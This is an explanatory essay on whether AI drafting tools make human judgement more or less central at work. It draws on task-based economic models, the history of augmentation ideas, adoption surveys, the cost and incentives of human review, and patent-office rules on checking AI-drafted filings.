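# Does AI that drafts and edits work make human judgement more or less central?

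## What drafting tools do, and what augmentation, replacement and judgement mean

A drafting tool is AI software that writes or edits text, code or other work for a person to accept, change or reject. Office programs, email clients and code editors now include such tools, and people use them at work for emails, reports, contracts and software. Researchers disagree about whether human judgement becomes more or less important to the work when the person's part is to check and change a draft.

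Suppose a client has inherited some money and asks a financial adviser whether to pay off a mortgage with it or invest it. The adviser looks at the mortgage rate and the client's age and other savings, and decides the client should pay off the mortgage. To write the letter to the client, the adviser types a few lines into a drafting tool (pay off the mortgage, the reasons, keep it friendly), and the tool returns a page of fluent prose within seconds. The adviser reads it, sees that it leaves out the bank's charge for early repayment, adds a sentence about the charge and sends the letter.

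Writing the letter is a task, one unit of work within a job. The adviser's job is a bundle of tasks: meeting the client, doing the sums, choosing a recommendation, writing it up and taking the phone call that follows. Economists speak of replacement, or automation, when a technology does a task that a person used to do. They speak of augmentation when the person keeps part of the task and the technology raises what they can do or the value of what they do. Choosing the recommendation took judgement, which means deciding what is worth doing, which result is good enough and what to do given the facts. Turning the recommendation into paragraphs used to take implementation skill, the ability to carry out a step once somebody has chosen it.

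In the review step, the adviser reads the draft and accepts, edits or rejects it, which people in the industry call keeping a "human in the loop". An adviser who missed the repayment charge and sent the letter would be showing overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that one should have corrected or rejected. Assisted performance is how well the adviser writes with the tool, and unaided performance is how well the same adviser writes without it. One can improve while the other declines. An adviser who stops writing letters may lose the skill, which is called deskilling, and a trainee who has never had to write one may not acquire it, which is called never-skilling.

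The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed Joyce Hatzidakis, a high school art teacher in California who uses a chatbot to write messages to parents. Hatzidakis scribbles a note, tells the chatbot what tone to use, rereads the result and has the chatbot edit it again if it is not quite right. Hatzidakis says that parents now complain less. The chatbot chooses the wording, but the teacher still decides what to tell the parents and whether the tone is right.

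### Replacing a task, augmenting a job

Economists split jobs into tasks because a machine seldom takes over everything a person does at work. The Strowger switch, a nineteenth-century invention, was an exception. It connected telephone calls automatically, which was nearly all that a switch operator did, and an occupation that once employed over 200,000 Americans has almost disappeared. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) open *The Turing Transformation*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, with this example, and then argue that most automation works out differently because most jobs have more than one task.

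Their simplest case is a job with two tasks, for which they write

Y = min(y₁, y₂).

Output Y is the smaller of the two amounts done, so doing more of one task adds nothing unless the other increases too. For example, if y₁ is letters, y₂ is recommendations and each takes an adviser an hour, the adviser can serve four clients in an eight-hour day. If a tool writes the letters and the adviser spends twenty minutes checking each one, a client takes an hour and twenty minutes and the adviser can serve six. The tool has replaced the adviser at writing letters, apart from the checking, and has also raised the adviser's total output by half.

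This does not necessarily mean that advisers as a group benefit. A firm with twelve clients a day needed three advisers before and needs two afterwards. Whether the third keeps a job depends on whether the firm can find six more clients, which cannot be worked out from the tasks alone.

### Three questions inside the word "augmentation"

People who call a tool augmenting may mean that a person stays involved, that the result improves, or that the person's skill gains value. Any one of these can be true without the others.

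Staying involved is the weakest of the three. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 college-educated professionals did writing tasks typical of their occupations, some with access to ChatGPT. Lecture slides by the MIT economist David Autor, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), give the average time as 17 minutes with the tool and 27 without. Grades rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 66th percentile. A person was present throughout, but a third of those with access said that they had submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited. Those who did edit were active for 3.3 minutes on average after pasting the text in, and the length of that time was not correlated with the grade. Noy and Zhang wrote that it was not obvious whether to read this as evidence of displacement or of augmentation. The tasks were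 short and the tool was an early one, so the experiment is a poor guide to what an adviser does with a letter today, but it does show that a person can be present without contributing to the result.

A skill can lose value even when people stay involved and the service improves. London taxi drivers study for three to four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps now give anyone with a phone the same routes, and taxi drivers' wages have fallen. The same maps let millions of people without that training drive for Uber and Lyft. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb recount this example in *The Turing Transformation*, where they write that "One worker's automation is another's augmentation" and warn that whether an engineer sees a task as automated or augmented has little to do with who gains from it.

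Autor's slides use "automation" for cases where expertise is no longer needed, though labour may remain, as in ride-hailing, and "collaboration" for cases where supporting tasks go but expertise remains, as in accounting. The financial adviser could fit either term. If clients were paying for sound advice, the tool has removed a supporting task. If they were mostly paying for clear and reassuring letters, the tool has replaced the adviser's expertise, as maps replaced the taxi driver's.

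### Judgement, implementation and prediction

Judgement has to be defined separately from implementation and prediction. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) distinguishes them with two examples. In the first, a worker designs a product. Calculating and drawing by hand take implementation skill, and computer-aided design software does much of that work. Seeing where the design could be better takes opportunity judgement, the ability to recognise that a piece of work can be started or improved. In the second, a physician treats a patient who has one of two diseases. An AI system may help identify the disease, which is prediction, defined in the paper as filling in missing information. Choosing a treatment after the diagnosis takes payoff judgement, the ability to know which action to take in a given situation.

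The adviser uses opportunity judgement to notice that the inheritance also calls for a new will, or that the draft needs a worked example, and payoff judgement to decide that this client, at this mortgage rate, should pay off the loan. The drafting tool does the implementation by something like prediction, filling in the page that would plausibly follow from a few typed lines. The distinction between the two kinds of judgement matters because, in Agrawal and colleagues' formal model, tools always raise the value of opportunity judgement but only sometimes that of payoff judgement.

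Judgement as defined here doesn't have to come from a person, though. The adviser could type in the client's circumstances and ask the tool what to recommend, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgement. The adviser would then only have to decide whether to take the tool's answer. People also have to acquire judgement, and Autor asks whether they can do so without "the sweat equity of grunt work", which AI increasingly does for them.

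### From "symbiosis" to "copilot"

The hope that computers would take over the drudgery and leave people the thinking is older than the personal computer. In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working day. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. Several hours of calculation would lead up to a few seconds of seeing the answer. Licklider acknowledged that this was a sample of one. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) drew from it a division of labour in which people set the goals, define the criteria and evaluate the results, while machines do the preparatory "routinizable work". He also noticed that clerical feasibility, more than intellectual capability, had decided which problems seemed worth attempting. In today's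 terms, making implementation easier would leave more room for opportunity judgement.

Licklider also recognised that machines could replace people. In some large military and information systems of the day, the remaining operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". Licklider did not consider this symbiosis. Licklider also thought machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions eventually, and that people and machines might work together for 10 years or 500 before then.

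Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, analysed a task similar to the client letter in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He divided writing a memo into planning, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing the copy and distributing it. He also described an "executive capability" that selects and supervises these steps, which is close to what economists now call judgement. He then imagined a writing machine that could assemble trial drafts from rearranged passages of old ones, so that the writer could write down thoughts in any order and sort them afterwards. He argued that improving even such a low-level step would change how the writer planned and thought.

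Engelbart's writer still supplied every word, but someone using a drafting tool today need not, and this affects what the tool can be said to augment. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) listed six gains that would count as augmenting the intellect of an attorney or an executive, among others. Three are solutions that are quicker, better or possible for the first time, and the other three are the same gains in comprehension. A tool that writes the adviser's letter provides a quicker solution, but the adviser may not understand the client's position any better.

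Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, popularised the idea of augmentation by calling the computer a bicycle for the mind. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Machine That Changed The World* interview, he recalled an article that ranked species by how efficiently they move. The condor came first and humans about a third of the way down, but a human on a bicycle easily beat the condor. According to Elmer-DeWitt (2011), in *Steve Jobs in 1980 on PCs as ‘bicycles for the mind’*, Jobs was using the phrase as early as 1980 and tried to change the Macintosh's code name to "Bicycle". The image suits a spreadsheet, because a cyclist does all the pedalling and steering. A person who asks for a finished letter is more like a taxi passenger, who still chooses the destination but doesn't drive.

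Software companies now sell the idea under names such as "assistant" and "copilot", which imply that the customer is in charge. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, runs inside Word, Excel and Outlook. Microsoft (2026) told customers at its Ignite conference that people power companies "with ideas, judgment, and expertise" and that its products expand what those people can do. The listing of Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* announcements describes Copilot as "a true collaborator, taking action while you stay in control". On the Cowork product page, Microsoft promises both "You stay in control" and "All you have to do is delegate". These are a seller's claims, and they conflict slightly. How much control a person keeps after delegating depends on what that person can still see and check, and experiments can measure that.

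### Drafting tools in late 2026

The most modest tools are inline suggestions, which offer the next few words or lines of code while a person types. The person accepts or ignores each one, and so makes small decisions constantly. A chat assistant produces a whole draft on request, as in the adviser's letter. Microsoft is also testing a feature called Today, which goes through a user's mail and meetings and prepares drafts without being asked. In Microsoft's description, "The draft is written and ready for you to edit".

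Agents are AI systems that go further, carrying out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. With Cowork, the user describes an outcome, and the agent plans the steps, works across files and applications, pauses for approval before actions such as sending an email, and returns what Microsoft calls "finished artifacts" for review. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork launches worldwide* reported that Microsoft presents the product as returning completed work rather than drafts or recommendations. The newest step is Autopilot, which Microsoft began rolling out to early-access customers at Ignite. It is always on, has its own account and a named human manager, and can follow up on emails or run a supplier review without a prompt. Users decide what work it takes on and can have it check with them before key actions. As tools progress from inline suggestions to Autopilot, people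 make fewer but larger decisions. Someone using inline suggestions judges every phrase, while an Autopilot's manager may judge a month's correspondence with suppliers.

Microsoft reports that nearly 80% of Fortune 500 companies use Cowork, but this does not show how many people in each company use it. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* indicator reports that in August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI daily, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. Daily use was higher in industries where people write and calculate for a living, at 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, compared with 8% to 17% in other industries.

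Drafting is only part of how people use AI at work. According to Gallup figures reported by HR Grapevine (2025), over six in ten workplace AI users used chatbots or virtual assistants, 36% used writing and editing tools and 14% used coding assistants.

The share of working time that involves AI is smaller still. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports May 2026 estimates from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which uses a nationally representative survey. It found that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs, but that its use took up 6.3% of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of them. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 20,275 US workers in the summer of 2026 and found that 8% of them accounted for half of all the hours saved. All of these figures are workers' own estimates, and the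 last survey used a non-random online sample, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Workers' accounts are consistent with AI speeding up tasks while leaving jobs mostly as they were. In organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees told Gallup in May 2026 that it had helped their productivity, while 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, but most report no change in mental effort. This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that AI will lead people to think much more or much less, though people are poor judges of their own mental effort.

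Researchers disagree about how AI drafting affects human judgement. Some economists argue that it makes judgement more central, because once anybody can get a competent page in seconds, the scarce ability is knowing what to ask for and what to do with the result. Critics argue that it makes judgement less central, because people approve drafts with little scrutiny, lose or never acquire the skills that checking requires, and come to rely on the tool for the decision as well as the prose. Others argue that the outcome depends on what companies choose to build, since developers can design a tool to take over people's work or to extend what people can do.

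## How human review of an AI draft is meant to work

In theory, human review combines a tool that writes quickly with a person who notices what is wrong. The person states the aim, gets a draft, checks it against the aim and the facts, accepts, edits or rejects it, and takes responsibility for the result. The financial adviser with the mortgage letter did all of this in a few minutes and needed a different kind of judgement at each step.

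### From the aim to the finished letter

To state the aim, the adviser has to choose the recommendation and decide which facts to give the tool. The draft left out the repayment charge because the adviser hadn't mentioned it. The adviser therefore has to know which facts make a case unusual, and to remember them unprompted if the tool starts writing at once.

Producing a draft with AI takes less thought, but the person still has to decide whether the tool suits the task. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four AI models on six kinds of document work common in regulated finance. All four copied fixed details, such as fees, from fund documents without an error. Their accuracy ranged from 32% to 99% when they had to work out whether an account's closing balance followed from its opening balance and transactions. Somebody who had only seen a model copy fees would have no reason to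 expect that it might do badly at checking balances.

The adviser has to check the draft letter against both their aim and the facts. To check the aim, they only have to remember what they meant, but to check the facts they have to open the mortgage contract, and nothing in the letter will alert them to a missing charge. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, points out that even a polished sentence in a patent application can have the wrong technical meaning or claim the wrong scope. Some people seem to notice that they can't check. In a small pilot by Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, participants were more confident that answers to complex problems were right than that they could prove it.

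How much a reviewer has to read depends partly on the tool's design. Ahuja calculated what share of the output a reviewer would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors within 1% of items. With a plain tool, the reviewer would have to inspect everything, because the output gave no sign of where to look first. When the tool had to cite its source and state its confidence for each item, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the tool also check its own work reduced the share only to 44% and took 2.3 times as long as the plain version. No human reviewers took part, and most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. On summaries of real filings, which are closer to a client letter, the stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right from wrong.

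The person can also have a second AI tool review the draft. *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026) describes a patent attorney who used one tool to draft arguments about what a patent's claims meant and another to review them. Wrong citations still reached the court.

The adviser accepts, edits or rejects the draft depending on what is at stake as well as how it reads, and might let a clumsy paragraph stand but not a wrong interest rate. Editing takes some implementation skill, and rejecting may take all of it, because the adviser then has to write the letter. An adviser who can no longer write one can only ask for another draft. If the tool has a button for accepting but nothing comparable for editing or rejecting, accepting also takes the least work.

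Someone then has to answer for the letter. If the client pays a charge that nobody warned them about, they will complain to the adviser or the firm. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026), a workshop white paper, lists clear accountability and recovery procedures among its conditions for AI to augment work. Here, recovery would mean knowing whom to tell and what to refund after a bad letter goes out, which a drafting tool does not determine.

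### Approving a plan before the draft

With an agent, the person may be able to review a plan before any draft exists. Suppose the adviser asks an agent to write to forty clients whose fixed-rate mortgages end this year. The agent first proposes to find the clients in the firm's records, look up current rates, work out each client's new payment, and draft the letters. The adviser approves or changes this plan before the agent starts writing.

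The plan lets the adviser correct a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix. An adviser who notices that no step covers repayment charges can fix forty letters by adding one line. But they have to judge the method without seeing its result, by asking whether the agent has understood the request, whether the steps are right, and what assumptions the plan depends on. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) consider this work demanding and prone to overreliance, because a plan is itself AI output and people may approve one that looks coherent. In their experiment with 214 people, prompting readers to look for a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance.

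Reviewers still need to read the letters after approving the plan, since an agent can follow a sound plan and still put the wrong rate in one of them. But approving the plan makes it tempting to read the letters less closely.

### What review costs

Whether the cycle is worth going through depends on its total cost compared with doing the work unaided. For one letter, that cost is

total cost = time to instruct and review + time to fix the errors caught + (rate of errors missed × cost of an error).

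The figures in this example are invented. An adviser takes 60 minutes to write a letter unaided, and 4% of these letters contain a serious error. With the tool, the adviser spends 5 minutes on instructions, and 10% of the drafts contain a serious error. A careful review takes 15 minutes and catches 70% of those errors, while skimming takes 3 minutes and catches 10%. Fixing an error takes 30 minutes, and missing one takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later.

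With careful review, instructing the AI and reading its draft take 20 minutes per letter. The adviser catches errors in 7 letters out of 100, and fixing them adds an average of about 2 minutes per letter. Another 3 letters out of 100 go out with an error, which adds an average of 18 minutes per letter. The total is 40 minutes, compared with 62 for skimming the draft and 84 for writing without AI.

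| Minutes per letter (invented figures) | Unaided | AI draft, careful review | AI draft, skimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing or instructing | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewing | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| Fixing errors caught | 0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Adviser's own time | 60 | 22.1 | 8.3 |
| Letters sent with a serious error | 4% | 3% | 9% |
| Total if a missed error costs 600 minutes | 84 | 40 | 62 |
| Total if a missed error costs 2,000 minutes | 140 | 82 | 188 |

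Careful review is better than writing unaided, however much time an error loses, because it is faster and lets fewer errors through. Skimming is faster still, but it is better than careful review only if a missed error loses less than 230 minutes, and better than writing unaided only if it loses less than about 1,030. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes that studies report this break-even cost of an error alongside any claim about time saved. The paper contrasts a "stopwatch view", which counts only the minutes until the worker hands the letter over, with a "ledger view", which also counts the errors that get through. On the stopwatch view, the adviser who skims is the most productive of the three.

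Real review can take much longer than 15 minutes. *GDPval* (2025), a test by OpenAI of AI models on professional tasks, found that experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's output. Its formula for the time needed to try the model once and then fix the result adds the model's running time, the expert's review time, and, if the output needs fixing, the time to do the task by hand. OpenAI had announced that its models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. According to Lijo, the formula gives a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5, and review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if the output were always right. Later models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't raise the limit as long as an expert still reads everything. The formula also doesn't account for errors the expert misses.

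In Lijo's model of checking, a better tool mostly doesn't lead to fewer mistakes in the finished work. The longer a worker looks, the more likely they are to find an error, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. A worker who wants the lowest total cost stops when another minute is no longer worth it. With a better tool, that point comes sooner, so the worker checks for less time and about as many errors get through as before. With Lijo's illustrative values, errors remain in 0.85% of the work until the tool's own error rate drops below that level, when the worker should stop checking altogether. Establishing that a tool is that good would take 352 drafts, all checked and all clean. The exact result depends on the assumed relation between time spent and errors found, but the model implies that better drafts make less human checking worthwhile, even for a perfectly conscientious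 worker.

The invented letter shows the same effect. If a missed error loses the firm 600 minutes, careful review saves more time than it takes only when more than about 3.8% of drafts contain a serious error. Below that rate, the firm would do better to send the letters unread, provided that it knew the error rate. Workers who overestimate the tool will check too little, and Lijo shows that they look faster but lose time overall. With the same illustrative values, a worker who underestimates the error rate tenfold appears to save about 12 minutes per task but actually loses about 33.

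### Who gains from skimming

The adviser and the firm may not want the same thing. A carefully reviewed letter takes 22 minutes of the adviser's time, and a skimmed one takes 8. If the firm or the client bears the whole loss from a missed error, skimming saves the adviser 14 minutes per letter but loses the others 36 on average. The firm may not notice for some time, because 91% of skimmed letters contain no serious error, compared with 97% of carefully reviewed ones. The adviser would prefer careful review only if they bore more than about 230 of the 600 minutes lost to each error.

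Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, build a formal model of this conflict. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the output, or delegate it without checking, and chooses the option that best balances success and effort for themselves. The institution cares more about failures and less about the worker's effort. Huang and colleagues prove that the worker's choice changes abruptly, so of two workers who differ only slightly in how well they spot errors, one may check the output and the other not check at all. With AI, workers who check well become more valuable to the institution, and some who check poorly become less valuable. These results don't depend on workers being lazy or misplacing their trust. They are theoretical, but they suggest that the skill of evaluating work may replace the skill of producing it as the main difference between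 good and bad workers.

Paying for accuracy becomes a less effective remedy as tools improve. Suppose the firm pays the adviser a bonus for every correct letter. With the invented figures, careful review raises the share of correct letters by six percentage points, so the bonus has to be worth 230 minutes of the adviser's time to make up for the extra 14 minutes. If the tool's error rate falls to 1%, careful review raises the share by only 0.6 points, and the bonus has to be worth about 2,030 minutes, or 34 hours, for a letter that used to take one hour. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any payment rule that depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep people careful grows without limit as errors become rarer. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the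 same problem. In their account, a rational firm may respond by delaying adoption, accepting occasional failures, or even preferring a less reliable tool that keeps people alert.

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors in a random fraction of the drafts and pay a bonus only when the reviewer corrects one. The reward for care then depends on how many errors the firm plants, not on how often the tool goes wrong. In the invented example, if the firm planted an error in one letter in ten, a bonus worth about 230 minutes for each one caught would be enough however good the tool became, at an average cost of about 16 minutes per letter. The scheme only works if reviewers can't distinguish planted errors from ordinary ones, and the firm must make sure it never sends out a planted error.

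### When adding a person creates or destroys value

Firms often treat a human reviewer as a low-risk precaution, assuming that the worst a reviewer can do is waste a little time. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, tests this assumption with a computer simulation of three policies: a person alone, a machine alone, and the two combined.

For each simulated task, the program draws a performance score between 0 and 1 for the person and another for the machine, from ranges that depend on the task's difficulty. The combined score depends on how well the two work together. Without augmentation it is the average of the two. With moderate augmentation the program multiplies the average by a factor between 1 and 2, and with strong augmentation it multiplies the better of the two scores by that factor, up to a maximum of 1. The program then works out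 the economic utility as

u = (output × margin) − error cost.

Output rises with performance. The margin is the share of the output's value left after paying for the work. It is highest for the machine (0.7 to 0.9), lower for the person (0.4 to 0.6) and generally lowest when the two work together (0.1 to 0.5), because the firm then pays for both. The error cost applies only when performance falls short of perfect by more than a set threshold, and it grows with the shortfall.

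In an invented example of a hard task, the person scores 0.6, the machine scores 0.45, errors are heavily penalised, and the margins are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. Under one of Zanardelli's two rules for turning performance into output, the person alone roughly breaks even, at 0.01, and the machine alone loses 0.19. Combining them without augmentation loses 0.26, which is worse than either alone. With strong augmentation and a factor of 1.6, the combination gains 0.30 and is by far the best choice.

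Zanardelli found this pattern on average across 86.4 million simulated tasks. On hard tasks, combining person and machine gave the highest utility when it achieved augmentation, and could give the lowest when it didn't. On easy and medium tasks, the machine alone tended to do best. Where errors were heavily penalised, the augmented combination stayed ahead on hard tasks even when the machine was more skilled than the person. How the two worked together mattered more than the size of the multiplying factor. Combining them also made results vary less from task to task, which may explain why firms regard it as safe, but those results can be consistently poor.

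The simulation uses no real data, and its bad result for unaugmented oversight comes largely from assuming that the combination averages the two scores and costs more. Averaging describes review poorly, because a reviewer who misses every error in a good draft wastes their own time but leaves the draft as good as it was. Averaging fits better where reviewers change things that were right, or where two parties compromise. Experiments on people and AI working together are needed to find out whether real reviewers are closer to the average or the augmented case. In the model, the answer matters most for difficult tasks where mistakes are expensive, which is also where firms are most likely to insist on a human reviewer.

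### Who answers for the result

Professional rules make the person who reviews a draft partly responsible for its errors. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) receives many documents that lawyers draft with AI. Its *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) creates no new law but explains how existing rules and duties apply to people who use these tools. USPTO's *Artificial Intelligence Resources* page still lists the guidance as current, although the office has since replaced the separate guidance on AI and inventorship that parts of it rely on. Since November 2025, the same standard for deciding who counts as an inventor has applied to all inventions, whether or not anyone used AI.

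Lawyers may use AI to draft anything they submit to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). They generally do not have to disclose this unless the office asks or the use of AI bears on whether the invention can be patented. Whoever presents a document certifies that its statements are true to their own knowledge and that they have made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". According to the USPTO, this means they must review and verify the contents themselves, including every citation, and simply relying on the tool's accuracy does not count as a reasonable inquiry. An AI tool cannot sign a document or insert the signer's signature. If a lawyer submits a document with errors, the office may strike it out, end the proceedings or refer the lawyer for discipline.

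The rules also keep filing from becoming as easy as drafting with AI. An AI tool can fill in the form on which applicants list earlier inventions and publications, and can easily produce a very long list. The person who signs the form has to review each item and remove those that are clearly irrelevant, so a longer list means more work for the signer.

The office enforces these duties. Nikolaidis (2026), in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*, reports that in August 2026 it publicly reprimanded a California patent attorney over a chart submitted in a patent dispute. The chart contained AI-invented citations to the disputed patent's own record, which the attorney could have checked. The risk of a reprimand gives a lawyer more reason not to skim than the adviser in the invented example has. But the office mostly doesn't know which documents involved AI, so a lawyer who skims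 faces a reprimand only if somebody finds the error. The guidance also doesn't specify how long to spend checking or what method to use, and leaves the signer to judge how much inquiry is reasonable.

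## The view that cheap drafting makes judgement more central

Economists call two things complements if having more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if having more of one lowers the value of the other. Cheaper coffee machines, for example, raise the value of coffee beans and lower the value of cafés. Economists who expect judgement to become more central treat a drafting tool as a substitute for writing and a complement to knowing what to write. On this view, an adviser whom clients once paid partly for clear letters will be paid more for noticing what a client needs and recommending the right thing.

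Agrawal and colleagues model this argument formally in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. Their model has separate quantities for implementation skill, opportunity judgement and payoff judgement, so a tool can raise the value of one while lowering the value of another.

### Noticing the next improvement

In the simplest version, a worker improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round they notice a possible improvement with probability γ (gamma), which measures their opportunity judgement, and making the improvement brings a net gain of M. If they notice nothing, the work ends. Let V be the expected value of the whole process. With probability γ, the worker gains M and is back where they started, with V still to come, so

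V = γ(M + V), which gives V = γM / (1 − γ).

The fraction γ / (1 − γ) is the average number of improvements the worker makes before running out of ideas. It is 1 for a worker with γ = 0.5 and 4 for a worker with γ = 0.8.

Suppose a tool doubles M from 1 to 2. V rises from 1 to 2 for the first worker and from 4 to 8 for the second, so the gap between them doubles from 3 to 6. The tool helps both equally with each improvement, but the second worker has four times as many improvements to make. For example, one adviser might notice only that the letter omits the repayment charge, while another also notices that the client needs a new will, would understand a worked example better and should fix the interest rate before it rises.

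The second worker is still worth four times as much as the first, but the tool has doubled what a firm would gain by training somebody from 0.5 to 0.8 or by hiring the better worker.

The worker's gain from an improvement, M, is the improvement's value, which rises with skill and effort, minus the cost of the effort. A tool in this model raises the value, lowers the cost, or both, and makes extra effort less worthwhile. The worker therefore puts less effort into each improvement but still gains more, because the tool would make them better off even at their old level of effort, and they will only choose a lower level if it is better still.

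### Knowing which action to take

Payoff judgement works differently. In Agrawal and colleagues' example, a physician diagnoses a patient's disease correctly with a probability that rises with skill and effort, and knows a treatment for the diagnosed disease with probability α. Treatment helps the patient if the diagnosis is right and harms them if it is wrong. A physician who knows no treatment achieves nothing.

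For example, suppose the right treatment is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth −4. If an AI tool raises a physician's diagnostic accuracy from 70% to 90%, the expected value of treating the patient rises from 5.8 to 8.6. A physician who knows a treatment nine times in ten gains 2.52 from the tool, while one who knows a treatment two times in ten gains only 0.56. Payoff judgement and the tool are complements because a better diagnosis is only useful to a physician who can act on it.

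This holds only if the tool makes the diagnosis more accurate after the physician adjusts their effort. The formula in the physician example guarantees that it does. In the general model, a physician who relies on the tool may look so much less carefully that accuracy falls. If accuracy fell from 70% to 60%, the expected value of treatment would drop from 5.8 to 4.4. The physician with strong payoff judgement would lose 1.26, and the one with weaker judgement would lose 0.28. If each saved effort worth 2, both would still use the tool, but the physician with weaker judgement would gain more from it.

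If a drafting tool improves the letters of an adviser who knows exactly what each client should do, more of that knowledge reaches clients, but if the adviser skims the drafts and the letters get worse, the good advice is lost among the errors. *Prediction Judgment and Complexity*, an earlier paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, also found that prediction and judgement are complements only as long as judgement is not too difficult.

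### Who gains as the tools improve

To predict what happens to inequality, Agrawal and colleagues choose a specific formula for the chance that an improvement succeeds. The net gain from each improvement is then

M = α²Δ²s/4 + θ/s,

where Δ is the value of a successful improvement, s is implementation skill and θ (theta) is the quality of the tool. The first term is what the worker gains without the tool. The second is the tool's contribution, which is larger for people with less skill: a worker with s = 0.5 gets twice the boost of a worker with s = 1.

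The following figures are invented, with αΔ = 2 and a tool of quality 0.25.

| Worker | Value without the tool | Value with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5, γ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| s = 1, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| s = 0.5, γ = 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| s = 1, γ = 0.8 | 4 | 5 |

The tool halves the gap in value between workers who differ only in skill and widens the gap between workers who differ only in judgement. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if skill varies enough compared with judgement, the spread of values across all workers first falls as tools improve and later rises. In the table, judgement varies more than skill, so the spread rises from the start, even though the ratio of the best worker's value to the worst's falls from eight to five.

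Agrawal and colleagues use this result to explain why computers widened wage inequality while early workplace studies of AI mostly found the largest gains among less skilled workers. They suggest that AI is still in the first phase. That suggestion is hard to test because either finding fits the model at some stage. A proper test would measure the three skills separately, and they acknowledge that little research does this.

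Oddly, the formula also has workers cut their effort by exactly enough to leave the chance of success unchanged, so every gain in the table is saved effort, and nobody's finished work is any better. Similarly, in Lijo's model of checking, better drafts led people to check less, and about as many errors got through. Agrawal and colleagues treat V as a stand-in for wages, but employers pay for output, so saved effort would raise wages only if workers used it to produce more. The formula also removes any link between the tool and payoff judgement, so the prediction of rising inequality depends entirely on opportunity judgement.

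In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, written for general readers, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) made the bolder prediction that the distribution of judgement will increasingly determine the distribution of wealth and power. They expect AI to narrow the gaps between workers who differ mainly in how well they predict the right answer, as in call centres, and to widen the gaps between workers who differ mainly in judgement. Their main evidence for widening was a study of scientists by Aidan Toner-Rodgers. MIT disowned the study in May 2025, so the prediction of wider gaps now rests mostly on theory.

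### Why better tools might discourage full automation

Agrawal and colleagues argue that better tools can make it less attractive for firms to automate a job completely. This argument is only about whether automation or augmentation is more profitable. Goldfarb rejects the shorthand that augmentation is good and automation bad, according to Empiricrafting's *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*.

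In the model, a firm that automates a task has to specify the judgement in advance, in rules or training data, and the system can't adapt it to an unusual case. The system therefore detects fewer improvements than a person would and more often fails to find the right action. Small losses add up because each missed improvement ends the chance of finding later ones. If a worker detects an improvement 80% of the time and the system 72% of the time, the worker makes 4 improvements on average and the system 2.6. If the worker gains 1 from each improvement, the system has to gain 1.56 from each to match. If a better tool raises the worker's gain to 2, the system has to gain 3.11.

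However, this comparison improves only the worker's tool. It leaves the system's success rate and running cost unchanged, although the same advances in AI would presumably improve those too. If they doubled the system's gain as well, the comparison wouldn't change. The model also rules out a system with better judgement than the person. A system that noticed improvements 84% of the time would make 5.25 improvements on average, and could beat the worker while gaining less from each. In 2025 it was reasonable to assume that an automated system would follow fixed instructions whatever happened, but that is less reasonable for agents that plan their own steps and revise them as they go.

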